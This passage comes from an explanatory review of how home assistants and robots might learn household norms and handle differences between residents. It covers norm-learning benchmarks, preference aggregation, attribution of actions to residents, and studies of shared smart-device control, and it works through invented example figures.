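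The set-up may explain part of this. In the prompts Li and colleagues describe, the text mentioned sanctions against the newcomer, while sanctions against others appeared as a mark in the picture for one step. The models' record of past steps also showed only whether the newcomer had been sanctioned. A developer can fix this fairly easily by having the assistant record other people's breaches and what followed.

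Some models do learn something from other people's example in more familiar settings. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put six models into simulated group chats with unstated norms, such as answering bad news with a dark joke. The more examples Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen before their first mistake, the fewer mistakes they made afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The four open models showed no such effect. Chat norms are closer than zigzag queues to what models have read about, and many household norms probably fall in between.

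Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Teaching it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm worked best, raising joint success from 0% to 13.7%. The model became good at the training exercises, judging about 84% of moves correctly, but its beliefs still barely changed when it watched other agents.

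Penalizing breaches during training can also produce an assistant that mostly waits. Li and colleagues trained simple networks from scratch on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties, the networks reached nearly all their goals in the familiar café. With penalties for breaches and collisions, they reached only 11% to 16% of their goals, spent more than half their steps waiting, and still had joint success rates of only 8% to 13%.

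### Copying the quirks as well

A model that does find the norm may also pick up other people's habits. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a model as a newcomer among agents who shared their reasoning about exam questions only with those who followed a hidden style rule, and gave anyone else "No response." Some agents also had harmless quirks, such as using the made-up word "velmish", which the group didn't enforce. Models that followed the real rule better also copied more of the quirks, and one model described all the quirks as compulsory when it wrote out the norm.

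Children copy pointless actions too, but unlike the models, they do it less when it puts them at a disadvantage. When Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and gave members quirks that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet, the strongest model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

NormGym reports slightly more encouraging results. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents a habit unrelated to the norm. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight. But the test covered only norms it had already mastered, and its written beliefs generally included unfounded rules. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, had the same problem, and 43% of the rules it had written down by the end had no basis in the norm. A household assistant with that tendency might correctly learn to wait for Carmen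 at dinner but also wrongly infer that everyone must drink their coffee standing up.

### Reactions in a home

NormGym has one fixed norm at a time, and everyone sees every sanction at once. At Ana's, several norms apply to the same evening, and a breach may bring no visible reaction. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) sorts everyday punishment into confrontation, gossip and exclusion. People who choose gossip or exclusion avoid dealing with the offender directly and run less risk of retaliation. For example, Ana may say nothing to Ben and then complain to her sister on the phone.

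Such a complaint still counts as a sanction in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), because whoever hears it learns what is acceptable. It would be excellent evidence of the norm about the pans, but it was made on a private call, and an assistant that used it to infer house rules would probably violate a more important norm of privacy.

Whether people speak up about a breach depends partly on how much power they have. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) followed 257 people and collected 1,507 responses to norm violations. People were more likely to confront an offender if they had more power, had suffered from the breach themselves or valued the offender more. Those with less power were more likely to gossip. Family members usually value one another, so open rebukes may be more common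 at home than among strangers. But Carmen lives in her daughter's home and may feel it isn't her place to complain.

The assistant therefore needs a separate rate of rebuke for each resident. Suppose Carmen would object to 4% of breaches of a norm if she held it, and 0.2% if she did not. In the dinner example, her silence after Ben's breach would leave the probability almost unchanged at about 0.27. An objection from her would raise it to 0.89, more than the same objection from Ana. An assistant that used one rate for everybody would mostly learn the norms of whoever complains most. Culture also affects the rates. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021) cites earlier research in which openly confronting uncivil behaviour was more accepted in less individualistic societies.

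Delay makes it harder to tell which norm somebody broke. Suppose Ana is curt with Ben at breakfast. The evening before, he left a pan in the sink, dropped his boots in the hall and started his soup early. The assistant already knows that she minds the pan and the boots, and each broken norm has a 30% chance of making her curt. The probability that she would be curt is then 51% if she has no norm about soup and 66% if she has one. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, compared with 15 for a rebuke at the table.

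### Redone chores, moved objects and tone

Residents who don't object aloud may still redo the job. If Ana rewashes a pan that Ben has washed, she may think he did it badly, or she may just need the pan and have found a greasy spot. Rewashing is stronger evidence of a norm if she does it repeatedly and puts the pan straight back in the cupboard. Even then, it may express only a preference, since some people would rather rewash a pan than expect anyone else to wash it their way. People also tend to redo a chore after the other person has left the room, so Ben may never find out that he has broken a norm.

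Moved objects are easier for a robot to record but just as ambiguous. Suppose it puts the scissors in a drawer and an hour later they are on Carmen's sewing table. She may have corrected the mistake, or she may still be sewing. The robot should check again after she has finished. If the scissors are back in the drawer, she was using them. If they stay on the table night after night, she probably wants them there, though that doesn't mean she expects Ben to put them there too.

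Tone is a quick and often accurate sign of disapproval, but it varies from person to person. Ana's ordinary tone might be a rebuke if Carmen used it, so the assistant has to learn how each of them normally speaks. Irony causes further errors. In Jacniacki and Bilski's chats, the models backed down or apologised after 80.4% of direct callouts but only 61.4% of mocking ones. If Carmen says "Don't wait for me" to a table of people already eating, an assistant that takes her literally will record that they may start without her and miss her complaint that they did.

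Even a clear rebuke may have little to do with the act. In *What people learn from punishment* (2025), observers used a punishment to judge how wrong the act was or what the punisher's motives were, depending on what they already believed. If Ana and Ben have been arguing all week and she snaps at him for starting his soup early, her reaction is partly evidence about the argument. The assistant can compare it with how she reacts when Carmen's visiting friend starts early.

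Withdrawal is the easiest reaction to miss. If Carmen stops coming into the kitchen while the assistant is cleaning, it will record no problem if it counts only complaints. To notice her absence, it also needs a record of where people used to be. After each possible breach, it could note who did it, who was there, and what each of them did over the following day, even if they did nothing. Ordinary code can then do the multiplication to update the assistant's beliefs, which is safer than relying on a language model to revise its own.

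## Telling a shared norm from a difference between residents

Over 40 evenings, Ana and Ben each cooked 20 times. Ana washed her pan the same evening on 18 of her nights, and Ben on 4 of his. (All figures about this household are invented.) An assistant that kept one record for the whole home would find that the cook washes the pan the same evening 55% of the time, although Ana's rate is 90% and Ben's is 20%. It would predict too many dirty pans after Ana's dinners and too few after Ben's.

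### One rate or two

The assistant can check whether it needs separate rates by comparing how well one rate and two rates fit the record. The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the record. Here it is negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.

$$\text{One rate: } 22\ln 0.55+18\ln 0.45\approx-27.5$$

$$\text{Two rates: } (18\ln 0.9+2\ln 0.1)+(4\ln 0.2+16\ln 0.8)\approx-16.5$$

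Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone doesn't justify the extra rate. A common correction, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood for each extra parameter. The penalty is half the logarithm of the number of observations, which is ½ ln 40 ≈ 1.8 here. The gain is 11, so the assistant should clearly keep two rates. After only five evenings each, with four clean pans for Ana and one for Ben, the gain would have been 1.9 against a penalty of 1.2, which is too close to rely on.

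The test doesn't show why the two rates differ. If Ben mostly cooks on evenings when he gets home at nine, the difference might come from the late hour rather than from Ben. The assistant should compare Ana's late evenings with Ben's before it attributes the difference to the residents.

### Four explanations for Ben's pans

Even if the gap is due to the people, the assistant doesn't yet know whether Ana and Ben disagree about the rule. Tan and Ong's models of how people infer norms contain a single norm, which exists for everyone present or for no one, and attribute individual differences to what each person wants. An assistant built that way could only conclude that there is no norm or that Ben doesn't feel like washing up. To recognize a disagreement, it needs to track what each resident thinks the rule is.

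| Explanation | What would point to it | A question that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ben rejects the norm | He leaves pans on easy evenings too, in front of Ana, and goes on doing so after she has told him | "Is it all right to leave a pan until morning?" |
| He accepts it but falls short | He apologises, starts and gives up, or avoids using pans when he's tired | "Would you like a reminder after dinner?" |
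| He doesn't know of it | He washes up far more once he has heard about it | "Does anyone here mind when the pans get washed?" |
| He thinks it binds only Ana | He remarks on it when she leaves a pan, but not when he does | "Whose job is it to wash up the same evening?" |

If Ben accepts the norm but fails to follow it, the couple still share it, even if Ana is annoyed with him. If he has never heard of it, he may accept it once he learns of it. They disagree only if he rejects the norm or thinks it applies only to Ana, and in the second case they disagree about who it covers.

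A resident who rejects the norm is hard to tell from one who accepts it but falls short, because the first may still wash a pan when he has nothing better to do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how a program can allow for people who don't do what they want to do. In its model, a good or bad outcome that lies *d* steps ahead counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. Suppose a clean sink at seven in the morning is worth 14 points to Ben, washing up is worth −3, *d* is in hours and *k* is 1. At six in the evening, washing up at nine has a discounted value of −0.75 and the clean sink is worth 1, so he means to do it. At nine, washing up is worth the full −3 and the clean sink about 1.3, so he leaves the pan.

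Evans and his co-authors gave their program three walks in which someone ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. It calculated a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café, while a program that ignored temptation inferred the opposite. Their program can also account for false beliefs, such as not knowing that a noodle shop has closed. With only a few actions as evidence, it often couldn't identify a single explanation, and neither could the people who judged the same walks.

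Telling Ben about the rule would help distinguish some of the explanations, but not all of them. Suppose the assistant gives each of the four a probability of 25%. Ana then tells Ben that whoever cooks should wash up the same evening, and he does so on his next three nights. Say the chance of this each night is 20% if he rejects the rule, 50% if he accepts it but falls short, and 90% if he hadn't known of it or had thought it applied only to Ana. The probabilities become about 0.5% that he rejects the rule, 8% that he accepts it but falls short, and 46% for each of the other two explanations. Ana's remark corrected both misunderstandings, so Ben's response can't show which one he had. If he might reject the rule but wash up for a few days just to keep the peace, the 20% is too low, and the three nights are much weaker evidence against that explanation.

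The assistant should therefore ask an open question about whose job it is before it asks Ben whether he knows that Ana minds. Ben would learn from the second question that she does.

### Separate models and shared ones

The simplest method fits a separate model to each resident. This works for Ana and Ben, but not for Carmen, who has cooked only twice. She washed her pan both times, which gives a rate of 100%, but two evenings are too few for a reliable estimate.

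A better method is to assume that residents are similar until the evidence shows otherwise. One simple version adds a few imaginary evenings at the household's average rate to each person's record. With four such evenings at 55%, Carmen's estimate is (2 + 2.2)/6, or 70%. Ana's becomes 84% and Ben's 26%. Their estimates keep most of their difference from the average because their records are long.

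Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, do something similar with reward functions. They split the weights of each user *u* into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u$$

Weights can be negative, so one user can dislike exactly what another likes. The method worked on 60 invented users with preset tastes, where a user's own fitted reward predicted their choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's did. On two sets of real people's judgements of chatbot answers, the personal part did not improve predictions. For new users with only five examples each, adding it made predictions less accurate than the shared part alone, by about one percentage point.

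The failure on real data may not apply to a home. A household is closer to the invented data, where all the users judged the same answers, because Ana and Ben deal with the same pan in the same sink. The result with five examples is a more useful warning, because an assistant will often have about that much evidence on a new resident.

### Sorting evenings without names

Both of these methods need to know who cooked. Multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning tries to sort behaviour by purpose without being told who acted. In the 2011 approach, a program starts with rough guesses at, say, two reward functions. It calculates the probability that each one produced each evening's behaviour, re-estimates both from the evenings weighted by those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

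These early programs needed the number of groups in advance. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) let the number grow with the data and combined a base shared by all groups with a separate reward for each. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group recordings by how similar the behaviour looks, then learn a reward for each group. Their method also doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and in their tests it sorted behaviour better than an earlier method.

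None of these methods could separate Ana from Ben using the pans alone. If the record only shows whether someone washed the pan each evening, one cook who washes it 55% of the time looks the same as an even mix of a 90% cook and a 20% cook. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the same problem in surveys. One comparison per person can't distinguish a group that is indifferent from one that is evenly split, but under mild conditions two per person can. In the kitchen, it would help to know which pairs of evenings had the same cook, even without knowing who it was. The two evenings in a pair would match about 75% of the time if there were two such cooks, and about 50% if every cook washed the pan 55% of the time.

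More detailed recordings help too, since Ana may also wipe the hob and hang up the cloth. But the groups a program finds may not match the residents. It might put Ben's early evenings with Ana's and keep his late ones separate, which would hint that he accepts her norm but falls short when he's tired.

### The vote hidden in pooled answers

An assistant can also learn by asking residents which of two outcomes they prefer. The usual training method gives each outcome a single score and assumes that people mostly choose the higher one, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when people differ and the data leave out who answered. They call such missing information hidden context, and proved that the learned scores rank the outcomes by Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each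 option *a* by its average chance of being preferred to the options in the set *A*:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of answers that favour *a* over *b*, and it is one half when they are the same option.

Suppose Ana and Ben answer equally often about washing the pan after dinner, soaking it overnight or leaving it dry on the hob. Ana prefers washing, then soaking, then leaving it dry. Ben prefers soaking, then leaving it dry, then washing. They split evenly on washing against either alternative, but both prefer soaking to leaving the pan dry. The Borda counts are 0.50 for washing, 0.67 for soaking and 0.33 for leaving it dry, so the assistant soaks the pan.

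Washing up just before bed could replace the dry pan in the list of options. Ana and Ben both like this less than washing up after dinner, but Ana prefers it to soaking and Ben doesn't. Washing up after dinner now beats soaking by 0.67 to 0.50. Neither resident has changed their mind about those two options, so whoever wrote the list settled their disagreement, probably without noticing it.

The count also doesn't measure how much anyone minds. Siththaranjan and his co-authors imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes it mention the grant less. The few who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. Borda count matches average utility if people's preferences vary randomly in the same way for every option, but at Ana's they vary a lot for pans and little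 for shoes. No method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone.

The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any option any score. Halpern and colleagues report that a more restricted model can do worse, and can even rank an option below one that everybody likes less. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show in *Differential Voting* that changing the formula that training minimises changes the voting rule, so a developer can at least choose the rule deliberately.

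Siththaranjan and his co-authors also proposed a way to detect hidden context, called distributional preference learning. The model learns a spread of scores for each option as well as an average, and from these it computes

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the averages}}{\text{variance of the averages}+\text{average variance within options}}$$

A low value suggests that something missing from the data affects the answers. A test of the method used comparisons of chatbot replies that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version gave 0.89 and 0.77 for the two sets separately and 0.53 for the mixture. At Ana's, a wide spread for pans and a narrow one for shoes would be a reason to look for a disagreement about pans. It wouldn't prove one, because a single person whose answers change from day to day also produces a wide spread.

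### When one person's record points two ways

Such a person is the subject of a benchmark from August 2026. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, wrote 541 cases about 40 invented people whose records don't support a single answer:

- In 193 cases, a preference depends on something the request leaves out. For example, someone cycles to nearby places but takes public transport to unfamiliar ones.
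- In 121, the person keeps switching, such as between two ways of exercising.
- In 227, sources disagree, such as a written policy and a spoken exception to it.

In the main test, a model received 8 to 11 relevant memories, six others on related subjects, and an ordinary request. Two other models graded its reply from 0 to 4 on each of five skills: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for missing information, and keeping to the memories. The table gives the average total out of 20 for the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

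| Kind of conflict | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on context | 14.79 | 14.96 |
| Sources disagree | 11.92 | 11.58 |
| Behaviour keeps switching | 10.81 | 10.14 |

Even the best model averaged below 15. All five models were worst at asking for the missing information. When behaviour kept switching, they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for keeping to the memories but less than 0.7 for asking. So they recounted the history accurately, then gave advice as if the behaviour had settled.

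Simple rules also failed. Choosing the option that the memories supported most often gave a tie in 28% of the context cases, and always trusting the latest entry doesn't account for the possibility that the person may switch back. The models matched their confidence to the evidence better when they chose a type of response before writing it, such as a question, a conditional answer or a suggestion for a reversible trial.

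All these conflicts lie within one person's records, and that person can often settle them. For example, the assistant can ask Ben when he likes to exercise if his records conflict. But if Ana and Ben disagree about pans, neither can answer for the other. The scores therefore don't measure how well a model would handle a disagreement between two people.

The lesson about storage does apply to households. In a second test, memory systems had to extract the records from long conversations, and they preserved between 46% and 92% of conflicts in full, depending on the system. They often kept the facts but lost the context, time or source that explained them. A note that pans are "sometimes washed the same evening" similarly leaves out Ana and Ben. The assistant should store who cooked, when, and what else was going on.

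### Crediting the right person

It may name the wrong resident, though. Chen, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning*, trained programs to work out which resident had set off each motion, door or chair sensor. On three datasets with up to four people, the best versions were right about 76% to 82% of the time over stretches of 16 events. Errors also build up over longer stretches. On the dataset with the most natural behaviour, one version's accuracy fell from 91% over short stretches to 46% over 128 events.

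In one recording, a resident put a bag on the couch and went to the bathroom. The couch sensor switched off late, one second before the bathroom sensor came on. The program attributed the bathroom visit to the other resident, probably because nobody could have walked there in a second, and kept the two swapped for most of the next eight minutes.

Suppose the assistant attributes one evening in five to the wrong cook. Ana then seems to wash up 76% of the time and Ben 34%. With 15 clean pans out of 20 for Ana and 7 out of 20 for Ben, the gain from using two rates falls from 11 to 3.3. If the assistant knows how often it errs, it can recover Ana's true rate *a* and Ben's true rate *b* by solving 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.76 and 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.34, which gives 90% and 20%. It can't correct for errors it doesn't know about. If it confused Ana and Ben on 20 of the 40 evenings, 10 of them Ana's, both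 would seem to wash up 55% of the time.

The assistant can also miss someone when residents share a chore. When two people set off a sensor together, Chen and colleagues' programs attributed the event to too few people in 57% to 65% of cases. If Ben washes the dishes while Ana dries, the assistant may record only one person.

An assistant that talks to residents can also tell them apart by voice. *AFA* (2026) describes a system that identifies the speaker and consults only the memories stored for that person. This raised correct attribution from 35.7% to 61.3%, so the system still often attributes one resident's preferences to another.

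### Absences, guests and changes

Residents who are seldom home leave little evidence. If Ben took a job that kept him away most of the week, Ana might cook on 36 evenings out of 40. With the same two rates, the pooled figure would rise to 83%, as if the home had adopted her rule. The shared part of Eldagla and colleagues' model has the same bias because it weights users by how much data they have. Giving each resident's rate equal weight avoids this, although Ben's own rate becomes less certain with so few evenings. Good overall performance does not rule out a problem. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) warns that pooling lessons across users can raise an assistant's success at tasks while it forgets how each user wants them done.

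Guests provide misleading evidence about a household's norms. When Ana's sister stays for the weekend and leaves a pan in the sink, nobody objects, because she's a guest. The assistant should exclude both her conduct and the lack of reaction to it from its estimate of the norms. If she stays for months, the assistant will have to decide when to start including her. A good sign that it should is that Ana begins to sigh at her sister's pans too.

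Illness often changes what people do only temporarily. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026), a robot has to find objects in a home where the resident falls ill and later returns to the old routine. Nobody tells the robot about the illness, and it searched better when its past sightings remained available. An assistant that overwrote Ana's record whenever her behaviour changed would have to relearn her usual routine after each illness.

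Suppose Ana has flu and leaves her pan six nights in a row. The test that separated her from Ben also separates these nights from her earlier 20, with a gain of 9.5 against a penalty of 1.6. The assistant should require a larger gain here than it did for Ana and Ben, because it chose where to divide the record after seeing it. It also shouldn't assume that her norm has changed. If she still sighs at Ben's pans, she expects the same of him as before.

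A norm has to cover anyone who moves in. If Ben's brother took the spare room, the old record would still be evidence of what Ana expects of Ben, but not of what she would expect of his brother or what his brother would accept. In his first weeks, the brother would probably break rules simply because he didn't know them. The assistant should therefore store each norm with a list of who was living in the home when it gathered the evidence.

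## How real households handle differences over robots and smart devices

Before an assistant can learn any norms, someone has to link it to an account and tell it who lives in the home. In Ana's household, Ben would do this because he enjoys gadgets. Studies of shared thermostats, cameras and speakers suggest that setting up the assistant would give him an advantage over Ana and Carmen for as long as the household kept it.

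### The person who sets it up

In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) studied 18 people in smart homes with more than one user. The residents who knew most about technology had access to more of the devices' functions, saw more of what the devices and other residents were doing, and could stop others from using the devices. *We Just Use What They Give Us* uses a survey and interviews to distinguish "pilots", who add new functions to a home, from "passengers", who don't. It found that pilots and passengers often lived together. Their homes reflected the pilots' values, and the passengers found it harder to fit the devices into their daily lives.

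One person can end up with more control over a home's smart devices without anyone having bad intentions. For *It becomes more of an abstract idea, this privacy*, Kraemer, Chalhoub and colleagues (2023) gave British families smart devices of their choice and followed each family for about six months. Six families joined and five finished. Carla and Aaron wanted equal control of their security cameras, but his Android app had options that they couldn't find in her iPhone app, so he ended up doing all the administration. In another home, Frank had programmed kitchen lighting that his wife Cassie didn't know about. She told the researcher that she learned of new features "When I see Frank doing it."

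The problem persists. A participant in *Control in Context* (2026), a study of how people operate smart homes, reported that his wife couldn't change a routine he had added in one of their apps.

An assistant that learns norms could make the imbalance worse than a camera does. If only Ben's phone can correct it, it will receive only his corrections, and within a few months it will treat his view of the pans as the household's. Ben might also describe the others wrongly during setup. Kraemer, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes*, surveyed 850 UK residents about their homes and the people in them. Men said that 42% of the women who hadn't set up the system were uninterested in configuring it, while women said this of about 29%. The men and women were describing different people, so the gap may partly reflect real differences in interest.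 Still, it would be safer to let Ana and Carmen tell the assistant what they care about than to rely on Ben's description.

### The thermostat

Anyone at home can turn a dial on the wall, but when an app controls the heating, the person who installed it may be the only one who can change the temperature. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, cite two earlier studies, one of them Geeng and Roesner's, in which residents clashed over the thermostat setting. They also describe how more technical residents can, sometimes by accident, stop the others from using controls that everyone could use before.

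In four of the British families, the men mostly dealt with security, lighting and heating, while the women set up the voice assistants. In rented homes, a landlord may control the devices. Pattnaik, Li and Nurse (2024), in *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments*, found that landlords owned or managed 80.3% of the smart thermostats in the shared homes they surveyed. They also cite research on abusive relationships in which one partner uses the temperature, hot water and lights to control the other.

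These findings are about who can access the controls. They don't measure how often couples disagree over the temperature, how far apart their preferences are or who gives way. If Ana wanted 20 °C and Ben 18 °C, these findings wouldn't justify assuming that they would be content with 19 °C.

An assistant has reason to be careful about what it infers from past settings. If only Ben has the thermostat app, a winter at 18 °C may reflect only his preference. It would be worth checking who could change the setting before inferring that anyone else accepted it.

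### Permission to use a device

One response to unequal control is to specify who may do what. He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, asked 425 Americans what rules they would want. Each participant considered one of 22 functions, such as seeing which lights are on, and decided whether a spouse, a teenager, a younger child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each be able to use it always, sometimes or never.

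The answers depended on who would be using the device, and differed sharply between functions of the same device, especially for voice assistants and doors. Nearly everyone would let a spouse use every function at any time, except deleting the device's log. Most would let other people adjust the lights and the thermostat, but only while those people were in the house. The Nest thermostat of the time didn't support that rule, because it gave an additional user access to either all of its functions or none.

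The exception for logs matters for an assistant that records who left which pan in the sink. Even people who trust each other to control access to the front door may not want any one of them to be able to delete those records.

He and colleagues' survey takes the owner's point of view, though. Participants decided what a babysitter should be allowed to do without hearing from any babysitters. The list also had no entry for someone like Carmen, a parent who lives in the home. The closest entry is the visiting relative, and an assistant that gave Carmen a visitor's permissions would insult her by treating her as a guest in her own home.

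Zeng and Roesner built an app that could restrict a device by person, role, or whether the user was nearby, and could let a restricted user ask for approval. Seven households in the Seattle area, including couples, roommates and families with children, used it for a month. Some participants didn't need the restrictions because they had good relationships and existing norms. Families with teenagers had more tension. Participants also wanted varied combinations of rules, and the app became harder to use as Zeng and Roesner added them.

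Some people didn't need the controls, which is encouraging, but Zeng and Roesner deliberately studied cooperative households. Such a sample is less likely to include a resident who resents being locked out of the heating.

Using something without permission often breaks no norm. *Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices* surveyed a representative sample of 483 people and found that 43% had experienced unauthorised use of a smart device, while only 19% or a little more had clearly experienced misuse. Whether people considered unauthorised use to be misuse depended on highly individual factors. Ana might be glad that Carmen uses her speaker without asking but furious if Ben's brother did the same. A list of permissions, or a system that ranks residents by priority, would not capture this difference unless somebody had entered it.

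### Rules that appear after a breach

In the British families that Kraemer and colleagues studied, the adults seldom stated rules to each other. In one family, Tobias once set up a webcam so that he and his wife Sylvie could watch their kitten while they were out. He sent the link to his mother, who could then see what Sylvie was doing in the kitchen. Sylvie told him she didn't like it. When the researcher later asked about cameras, Tobias replied that there would be none inside the house.

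The resulting rule is broader than Sylvie's objection. She had enjoyed watching the kitten and minded only her mother-in-law watching her. An assistant that had seen the whole episode might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the couple accept indoor cameras as long as nobody shares the link.

A reproach is also not always a sanction. Jaco checked the family's security camera on his phone, and for two weeks his wife Rosa lay awake listening to the phone buzz. She asked whether he had a second wife. He explained that the buzzing came from the camera app, and she accepted this because they both wanted the house protected. An assistant that heard only her question would have recorded an objection to phones in the bedroom.

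The reasons people give for a household rule may be no more reliable than their reproaches. Rosa and Jaco wouldn't let their teenage daughter Iria see the camera feed, and told her she might delete videos. Iria suspected they were really worried because everyone in her school year knew where she lived and boys kept cycling past to say hello. Her father admitted he always worries. An assistant that acted on the stated reason could have offered Iria a version without a delete button, which would have met her parents' stated objection but defeated the rule's purpose.

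### Roles that products can't follow

The same couple loosely shared responsibility for the camera. Jaco normally reviewed the recordings, but Rosa took over when his phone broke. She called hers a "secondary role", and she could fill in because she knew what he usually did.

Products handled it badly when one parent took over managing a device from the other. Carla and her daughter Ester set a smart speaker to recognise only Ester's voice so that Ester's brother couldn't use it. Aaron, the other parent, hadn't been there and later didn't know why the speaker wouldn't respond to him either. The family expected either parent to be able to manage any device, but the speaker had no way to represent this and didn't notify Aaron that someone had changed its settings.

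The study lasted half a year, which is long for this kind of research, so the researchers could observe things like a broken phone and a forgotten setting. But the families already wanted smart devices, and they received £200 in cash and devices worth £600 to £800. Kraemer and colleagues also looked for families with good relationships and excluded shared flats. The study is good evidence of how willing couples make a device work, but it provides little evidence about couples who can't.

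### Guests, parents and people to consult

In the 2020 survey, Kraemer and colleagues told UK residents about a couple, Grace and Oliver, whose smart home partly depended on their phones, and asked how the couple should accommodate guests.

| Recommendation | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Make the system work without a phone | 37 |
| Ask the guests what they prefer | 35 |
| Give no access, as guests don't need it | 17 |
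| Connect the guests' phones | 11 |

The top two answers conflict, though both are attempts to be considerate. Some respondents thought a good host asks, while others thought a good host spares the guest from having to think about it. Answers also varied with the kind of guest. Most respondents (59%) would give visiting colleagues no access, but for the couple's own parents the most common answer was to ask.

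The survey also covered how people should involve others in their home before installing a device. Respondents expected partners to consult each other about every kind of device. For housemates, their expectations depended on where the device would go, because they saw a speaker in a bedroom as private and one in the living room as shared. They thought adults living with their parents should involve the parents closely when installing any security, lighting or heating system, and more than three quarters agreed with each of the steps listed.

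Carmen's case is less clear because she is the parent but the home is her daughter's. Respondents' deference to parents might extend to her, or it might depend on the parents owning the house. Still, the survey suggests that many people would think it wrong of Ben to install an assistant and tell his mother-in-law afterwards.

These are opinions about invented people, collected in 2018 from an online panel that was comfortable with technology. They are better evidence of what people consider polite than of how they behave.

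### Homes that aren't families

Most research on shared devices concerns families. Pattnaik and colleagues instead studied unrelated people who share a home, surveying 149 residents and analyzing 46 Reddit posts. Nearly all the respondents rented privately, in homes with about four people on average.

The pilot and passenger roles often don't apply here. Several tenants may have equal rights to a device that none of them owns, and the landlord can control it from outside. Of the respondents, 52% had received no details from the landlord about the devices in their home. Landlords owned or managed 71% of the smart locks and 51% of the routers, but only 12% of the smart speakers, which tenants mostly bought themselves. An assistant installed by a landlord would therefore have an owner who isn't a resident and who may have preferences about the heating without living with the temperature.

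About 85% of respondents trusted the people they lived with, but half thought devices were less secure in a shared home than in a family one. More of them worried about their housemates' visitors (23%) than about the housemates themselves (14%). So a tenant may be happy for a robot to take instructions from everyone in the flat, but not from housemates' visitors.

In 34 of the 46 Reddit posts, the writer wanted to prevent privacy risks that had arisen from conflicts with roommates. One wanted to connect a light to a motion detector to keep roommates away from personal belongings. Another wanted help persuading a roommate not to buy a particular brand of vacuum cleaner, which the writer thought would invade their privacy. People who get along with their roommates have little reason to post, so this proportion can't be taken as typical. Still, some writers were trying to use a device against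 someone they lived with, or to keep a device out of the home, and an assistant in a shared flat should expect such requests.

### Where a robot may go

Robots can enter a room, which creates a problem that thermostats don't. In *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 American households, came to a lab furnished as a living room. Each household met a mobile robot that a researcher steered by remote control, marked on a plan of their home where such a robot could go, and discussed scenarios in which the robot might overhear or reveal something private.

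Members of some households couldn't agree on the rooms and marked different preferences on the plan. Others disagreed over whether the robot should keep data for months or years. One mother suggested sending the robot to check on her children in their rooms. Her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother could imagine the two of them "going back and forth" indefinitely. A woman in another household worried that someone might leave the robot recording and listen later to what the others had done all day.

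Most participants wanted each person to have a separate profile for their data and settings. Profiles work for reminders and private messages, but they don't help when two residents are in the kitchen and one wants the robot to announce itself while the other wants it silent. One man pointed out that recognising the user would be useless unless the robot also recognised "the person right next to you."

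Participants' views changed even within the two hours. Several households that had banned the robot from bedrooms and bathrooms reconsidered once they imagined it cleaning there. Others concluded that no chore would be worth the loss of privacy. A map of forbidden rooms drawn on the first day should probably expire after about a month, so that the assistant has to ask again.

Families may also disagree about which of their existing rules cover a robot. In 2020, Cagiltay, Ho and colleagues analysed design sessions with six families, each with a child aged 10 to 12, in *Investigating Family Perceptions and Design Preferences for an In-Home Robot*. The sessions used a doll's house, figurines and a robot that stayed switched off. All six families talked about the robot as a playmate. One girl called it a "buddy" and didn't want it to be just a dictionary. But a mother in another family refused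 to have it at game night, because their rule was no electronics. Whether that rule applies depends on whether a robot that plays along counts as a participant or an electronic device, which the family had never needed to decide before.

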